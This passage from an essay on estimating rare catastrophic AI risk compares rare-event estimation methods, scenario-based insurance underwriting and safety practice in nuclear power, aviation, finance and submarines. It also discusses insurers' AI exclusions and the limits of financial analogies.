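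ARC's newer method has beaten sampling in a much simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies small, untrained networks with random weights. The method tracks the mean, the variance and a higher-order measure of the shape of the distribution at each layer. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

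Ordinary sampling fails badly for very rare events. With 5,695 samples of an event that happens once in 570,000 tries, a researcher has a 99% chance of seeing none and estimating its probability as zero. In the remaining 1% of cases, the estimate is about 100 times too high. This is the peso problem in a setting where researchers can calculate the right answer and check it.

The method's guarantees hold only for random networks, and training gives a network the kind of structure that could link rare events. Wu and colleagues name trained networks as a key open problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works with trained language models but uses a form of sampling. ARC's original goal, a reliable estimate for a trained model without searching for failures, has not been achieved.

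### Scenarios, underwriters and other industries

Even a perfect forecast of harmful outputs would leave out the steps between an output and a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal to multiply three probabilities: that a model has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

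*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate these steps when no record exists. It divides catastrophes into those observed, those only imagined and those nobody has thought of. Under this proposal, an agency writes a detailed scenario of an imagined catastrophe. Insurance underwriters who had no part in writing it then estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it and writes another scenario.

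Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers what they would lose in a specific terrorist attack that has never happened. The insurers mainly estimate the size of the loss, but Carpenter and colleagues also want a frequency, which is harder to estimate.

| Yearly frequency | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
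| 1 in 1,000 | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 trillion | $0.5 billion |

The total is $0.8 billion a year, but an analyst who used only the quiet record would estimate zero. More than half of the total comes from the rarest scenario, whose frequency is the hardest to judge. If that frequency is 1 in 1,000, the total rises to $5.3 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the risk. They measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimate and assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If vivid stories make underwriters overestimate the risk, the conclusion no longer follows. They discuss the danger that an alarming scenario will inflate an estimate, which could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful system. Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters is a sensible precaution,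 but it cannot replace the feedback that underwriters normally get from claims.

Touzet and colleagues compare five established industries and conclude that each combines estimates of likelihood with requirements that apply no matter how unlikely an event is.

| Industry | Estimates of likelihood | Requirements or tests that set likelihood aside |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yearly chance of damage to the reactor core | The plant must withstand specified accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe |
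| Aviation | Likelihood and severity of each hazard | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Expected yearly loss in money | Severity scores for known weaknesses |
| Finance | VaR and expected shortfall | Stress tests |
| US Navy submarines | Not accepted for safety certification | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

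The Navy's SUBSAFE programme excludes probability estimates from certification because nobody can verify them. Nobody can verify any estimate of catastrophic AI risk either. Inspectors can test a submarine's hull against known physical laws, but AI developers do not design a model's internal parts and can explain little of how they work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into systems that can be proved safe. Their claim that modelling has been shown to reduce risk in finance is too generous. Modelling probably reduced risk on ordinary days, but LTCM and UBS used their models to justify positions that nearly destroyed LTCM and badly damaged UBS.

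### What insurers' exclusions and prices reveal

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate AI losses well, and some have chosen not to cover them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, for use from January 2026.

An insurer might use such a clause even if it expects few claims, because the claims could all come at once. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single flaw causes every claim, the expected payment is still $10 million, but it comes entirely from a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $10 billion. The insurer would need enough capital to survive that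 year, and its premiums would have to cover the cost of holding that capital.

An exclusion is therefore evidence that an insurer is uncertain about the risk or fears correlated losses, but only weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. An insurer might also exclude AI because it expects many small lawsuits that it cannot yet price.

Premiums would be more informative, and some insurers do cover AI errors, including the reinsurer Munich Re since 2018. But insurance policies cap payouts, and the price of a policy that pays up to $25 million contains almost no information about a loss of $25 billion. AI failures have no real equivalent of deep out-of-the-money put options, whose prices reflect investors' fear of a market crash.

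### The case for giving the quiet record some weight

A few quiet years are strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts. Someone who in 2023 put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 50% should have expected only a 12.5% chance that the next three years would pass without one. If that person had considered a yearly chance of 1% equally plausible, the quiet years would have lowered the probability of the 50% view to about 11%.

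People can also use fat tails to justify any estimate. A yearly expected loss of $1 billion could come from a $1 trillion disaster once in 1,000 years or a $1 quadrillion disaster once in a million years, and no feasible period of observation would refute either. As with rare disasters and share returns, a claim about AI risk has to be testable. Anyone who claims that the risk is high should name an observation that would lower their estimate, such as a low rate of serious incidents in independent reviews of test records, and anyone who claims that it is low should be ready to raise theirs if such reviews keep finding previously unnoticed incidents.

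Some researchers expect AI to cause harm in much the same way as earlier technologies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects will spread gradually because organisations change slowly even when technology improves fast. On this view, people will have time to find failures while they are small and correct them with regulation, liability and better engineering.

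The incidents of 2026 partly support the expectation of gradual correction. No catastrophe followed, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic paused some training and strengthened its security, according to the OECD entry. Industries normally learn this way, but it depends on finding failures in time. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest one, though the search lasted two days once it began. Gradual correction is a reasonable expectation for failures that occur on a small scale first, but less so for failures that have no small version or that affect copies of a widely used model all at once.

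### Where the financial analogy stops

A bank estimating the risk of a share portfolio has about 250 new prices a year for each share, often going back decades. Even so, it has trouble estimating a loss that happens once in 40 years. AI incident records are irregular and depend on what companies decide to look for and publish, so anyone applying the same statistical methods to AI has much less usable data.

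Financial losses also have a common unit, so a bank can add a loss on bonds to a loss on oil. No agreed scale combines a stolen database, a wrong medical diagnosis and a death, so a tail index for AI harm would depend on how the researcher converted these harms into a single unit.

Financial modelers can learn from past crises because crises recur and most investors survive them. Barro pooled data on disasters from many countries, and option traders learned from the crash of October 1987. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have no earlier ones to learn from, and they could not revise their models after human extinction, the worst outcome that the surveyed experts considered.

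Economists cannot rerun October 1987 with half as much portfolio insurance, but an AI developer can copy a model, ask it the same question a million times and examine the calculations behind each answer. This ability let Jones and colleagues check their forecasts and let Anthropic search 141,000 old test runs for the same mistake. However, a test of a single AI system leaves out the people, companies and other AI systems that will react to it. In 1987 and 1998, the largest losses came from the way many firms reacted to one another.
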